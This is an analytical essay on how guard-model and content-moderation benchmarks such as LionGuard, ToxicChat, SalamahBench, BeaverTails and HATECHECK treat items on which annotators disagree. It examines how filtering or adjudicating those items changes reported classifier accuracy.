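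The software company Copyleaks (2025) used a much stricter filter to test its own text-moderation model. It put together 100,000 texts, checked the labels with two language models from other companies and kept only texts with a unanimous result. It also discarded "any borderline texts". A second team wrote and labeled 20,000 more, again requiring complete certainty about every label. On this second set, the model caught 98.48% of the 10,000 harmful texts and wrongly flagged three of the 10,000 others.

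Copyleaks doesn't report how many texts it discarded. If it discarded a tenth of them, the model's 99.2% accuracy on the rest means its accuracy on the full set could be anywhere from 89% to 99%.

Language models and people also filter out different items. All three annotators called comment 4 ("I could murder a coffee") safe, but the invented classifier flagged it. If one of two language models had made the same mistake, the filter would have dropped the comment, and the classifier's error would not have counted against its score. A test set filtered by other models may therefore be easier for models in particular.

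*LionGuard* used three language models to label texts for a safe-or-unsafe classifier for Singaporean English. It kept only the texts on which all three models agreed, and dropped those with 2–1 votes instead of labelling them safe. That left 99,597 of 138,000 texts, or 72.2%. The 138,000 include the test portion, so the filter seems to have applied to the test set as well.

People agreed less often on the same material. Three crowdworkers labeled each of 11,997 texts, and all three gave the same answer on only 52.9%. The developers then compared human and model labels on just the 3,332 texts, 28% of the total, where the crowdworkers were unanimous and so were the models. The labels matched on 94.1% of these. This is good evidence that the models can label clear cases, but it doesn't show how well they label the rest.

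ToxicChat, a set of 10,166 prompts from users of a chatbot, leaves out easy safe prompts when testing classifiers. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) first ran the prompts through Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, and treated those with very low scores as non-toxic without showing them to people. This applied to 4,668 of the first 7,599 prompts. They then tested classifiers only on prompts that people had labeled. Leaving out easy safe prompts lowers accuracy, which is the opposite of what usually happens when disputed prompts are left out. F1 stays the same as long as the classifier doesn't flag any of the omitted safe prompts.

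### Adjudication, discussion and single votes

*SalamahBench* kept all 1,440 of its Arabic chatbot responses in the test, including 204 on which two experts disagreed and a third decided the label. Among the guard models tested, Qwen3Guard was 84.7% accurate, Llama Guard 4 65.3% and PolyGuard 59.0%. PolyGuard made 590 errors, so even if it got every disputed response wrong, at least 386 errors were on responses where the first two experts agreed. It caught only 6.7% of the unsafe responses, and its accuracy was 1.4 points higher than it would have been if it had labeled every response safe.

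Lin and colleagues describe two labeling rules for ToxicChat. The first required at least three of four annotators to agree on a label. The second had two annotators label each prompt, and the team discussed every conflict until they agreed. The first rule probably applied to a trial set of 720 prompts that all the annotators labeled, and the second to the rest. The team reports 96.11% agreement on the trial set and doesn't mention dropping any prompts because of disagreement.

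*BeaverTails* (2023) is a dataset of questions and chatbot answers in two versions. The smaller version has 30,207 pairs, each labeled by a single crowdworker, so its widely used test set has no split votes. The larger version has 3.34 annotations per pair on average, and crowdworkers agreed on 81.68% of safety labels. *Disentangled Safety Adapters* used the smaller version's test set of about 3,000 pairs.

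People would presumably disagree about many of those pairs too. If two annotators would also agree 81.68% of the time there, a classifier that always gave the more common opinion would score only 82–90% against single votes. The higher figure assumes that every pair is equally disputed, with each annotator giving the more common answer about 90% of the time. The lower figure assumes that people agree completely on some pairs and answer at random on the rest. The disputed pairs remain in the data, but single votes don't show which ones they are.

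The next table summarises the rules. "None reported" means none removed because of disagreement.

| Test set | Votes per item | Treatment of split votes | Share excluded | Individual votes public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HATECHECK | 5 | Drops sentences below 4 of 5, with others from the same template | 4.4% | Yes, including dropped sentences |
| WildGuardTest | 3 | Majority; drops items on which no two agree | About 1.5% for prompts | Unclear |
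| Aegis 2.0 | Usually 3 or more | Majority; "Needs Caution" counts as safe | None reported | Unclear |
| ToxicChat | 2, or 4 in the trial | Discussion, or 3 of 4 | None reported | Unclear |
| BeaverTails, smaller version | 1 | No split votes possible | None reported | One label only |
| MLCommons v0.5 check of Llama Guard | 3 | Majority | None | No, because the responses are withheld |
| X-Sensitive | 3 or more | Sensitive if someone says yes and nobody says no | None reported | Unclear |
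| LionGuard | 3 language models | Drops texts without consensus from the safe-or-unsafe data | 27.8% | Unclear |
| SalamahBench | 2 | A third expert decides | None reported | Unclear |
| Copyleaks, larger set | 2 language models as a check | Drops all but unanimous texts | Unpublished | No |

Few test sets for guard models strictly filter out disputed items. WildGuardTest, Aegis 2.0, ToxicChat and SalamahBench all keep most or all of theirs in some form. Test sets that use language models as voters exclude the largest share of items.

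### Good reasons to leave disputed items out

Testing whether a classifier can do one particular thing requires items with clear answers. HATECHECK includes 133 sentences that deny a hateful statement, such as one saying that no member of a group deserves to die. Perspective got 3.8% of them right, and two BERT classifiers got 12.8% and 12.0%. These scores show that a test set with few disputed items can still be very hard. People hardly disagreed about these sentences, so the labels don't explain the errors.

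A high score on such a test is weaker evidence than a low one. SiftNinja, a commercial classifier, got 96.2% of the same non-hateful sentences right, but it caught only 7.9% of openly expressed hatred, so it was probably labelling nearly everything non-hateful. Vidgen and colleagues, who designed the prompts in their own benchmark to be clear-cut, similarly say that a bad result reveals a weakness but a good one doesn't establish that a chatbot is safe. Tests of this kind can show that a classifier fails on negated hate, for example, but not how often it will be wrong on a platform.

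Developers can also use undisputed items to check that an update has not made a classifier worse. Suppose a new version changes its answer on 40 items, and the population would consider every change an improvement. If the labels match the population's view 99% of the time, nearly every change will register as a gain. If the items are disputed and the labels match it only 60% of the time, about 24 will register as gains and 16 as losses, and the developers may spend days investigating errors the update did not make. A small gold set therefore works better for this check. Passing it is evidence that the new version still handles clear cases, but an update could pass while getting much worse at sarcasm.

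Wrong labels are a problem for public comparisons too, and they are the basis of Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's argument for testing only on agreed items. Copyleaks also argues that discarding borderline texts makes head-to-head comparisons fairer. It has a point, because Copyleaks defined the categories of harm, and its competitors built their classifiers for other policies. OpenAI's classifier might use a different threshold for harassment and be just as accurate by OpenAI's rules. Such differences matter less when the test contains only flagrant cases. The result can then show, for example, that one product misses fewer flagrant cases at its default settings, but it doesn't establish the product's general error rate, because customers will also send it the kind of text that Copyleaks removed.

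More votes or a second review can often correct labels without removing items, as in WildGuardTest and SalamahBench. Both cost more than deletion, so a team with little money might reasonably delete the disputed items, provided it reports how many there were.

### Other reasons why scores differ

The gap between Copyleaks' recall of 98.48% and PolyGuard's 6.7% on SalamahBench does not show how much the treatment of disputed items affects scores, because the two tests also differ in language, kind of text, definitions of harm and classifier.

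Within a single test set, WildGuardTest, Llama Guard 2 had an F1 of 85.6% on ordinary prompts and 46.1% on adversarial ones, which disguise a harmful request, for example as fiction. Both groups of prompts had the same annotation procedure and majority rule. The 39.5-point difference is far larger than any gold–silver gap measured on moderation data, although F1 also depends on how many prompts in each group are harmful.

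The choice of items can affect a classifier's score as much as their labels do. Llama Guard flagged 4.8% of all responses, but flagged responses made up half of the 1,320 used in the MLCommons check of Llama Guard. It was correct on 54.2% of the flagged responses and 86.7% of the others. Weighting these figures by each group's share of all responses, without changing any labels or dropping any items, gives an overall accuracy of about 85%, compared with 70.4% on the sample.

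Training data can change how classifiers rank. BeaverDam, a guard model trained on BeaverTails, scored an F1 of 89.9% on BeaverTails, compared with 84.4% for WildGuard. On the responses in WildGuardTest, WildGuard scored 75.4% and BeaverDam 63.4%. Each model scored higher than the other on data from its own developers, and a likely explanation is familiarity with the annotators' habits or the style of the texts.

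*CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a system for applying written safety policies, examined benchmark labels that changed when checked against a common policy. One cause was the unit of annotation, since some benchmarks label a prompt alone and others a prompt with its answer. The benchmarks also had different categories of harm and different purposes, with some built to measure successful attacks and others to find excessive refusals. Borderline items also caused changes, but in the BeaverTails sample most changes came from the unit of annotation and the mismatched categories.

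Without scores for one classifier on both versions of a test set, we can't measure how much leaving out disputed items changes its accuracy, but the change can't exceed those items' share of the full test set. Dropping every split vote from the MLCommons responses could change accuracy by at most 14.6 points, and restoring the 173 sentences to HATECHECK could change it by at most 4.4. For prompts in WildGuardTest, the limit would be about 33 points, though the real effect is probably much smaller.

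### Results at several levels of agreement

A benchmark's makers can keep every item, publish the votes and report scores for several levels of agreement, rather than choose a single threshold. The next table shows GPT-4o's scores on the Trento tweets by level of agreement, using Lu and colleagues' results.

| Tweets included | Number | Offensive | Accuracy | Offensive tweets caught | Inoffensive tweets flagged |
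|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 agree | 4,535 | 19% | 94.0% | 91% | 5% |
| At least 4 of 5 agree | 7,691 | 26% | 88.5% | 85% | 10% |
| At least 3 of 5 agree | 10,753 | 31% | 80.4% | 74% | 17% |

A developer who wants a regression test can use the first row, and a platform that receives a lot of borderline material can use the last. The column for offensive tweets shows that the rows differ in more than annotator agreement. If only the first row were published, readers would not see that GPT-4o misses about a quarter of the offensive tweets in the whole collection.

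Few of the benchmarks here come close to this. The LionGuard paper compares two thresholds only to choose its labels, then scores its classifier under one rule. SalamahBench does better with responses that Qwen3Guard classifies as "controversial". It reports a strict score that counts them as unsafe and a loose score that doesn't. For the chatbot Karnak 1, the share of unsafe responses is 19.8% on the strict count and 9.1% on the loose one. The corresponding shares are 9.2% and 4.2% for a second chatbot, and 4.4% and 1.5% for a third. The choice of count changes the share of unsafe responses but not the order of the three chatbots.

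HATECHECK includes annotation results for all 3,901 sentences, including the 173 dropped from the test set, so anyone can put those back and rescore a classifier. The larger version of BeaverTails also seems to allow this, since it has 333,963 labeled entries for 99,734 different pairs. A benchmark that can't release every vote could add a column with the number of annotators who chose the majority label, which would be enough to build both a gold and a silver version. Users would also need to know how its makers counted ties and "unsure" votes, and how many items they removed before release.
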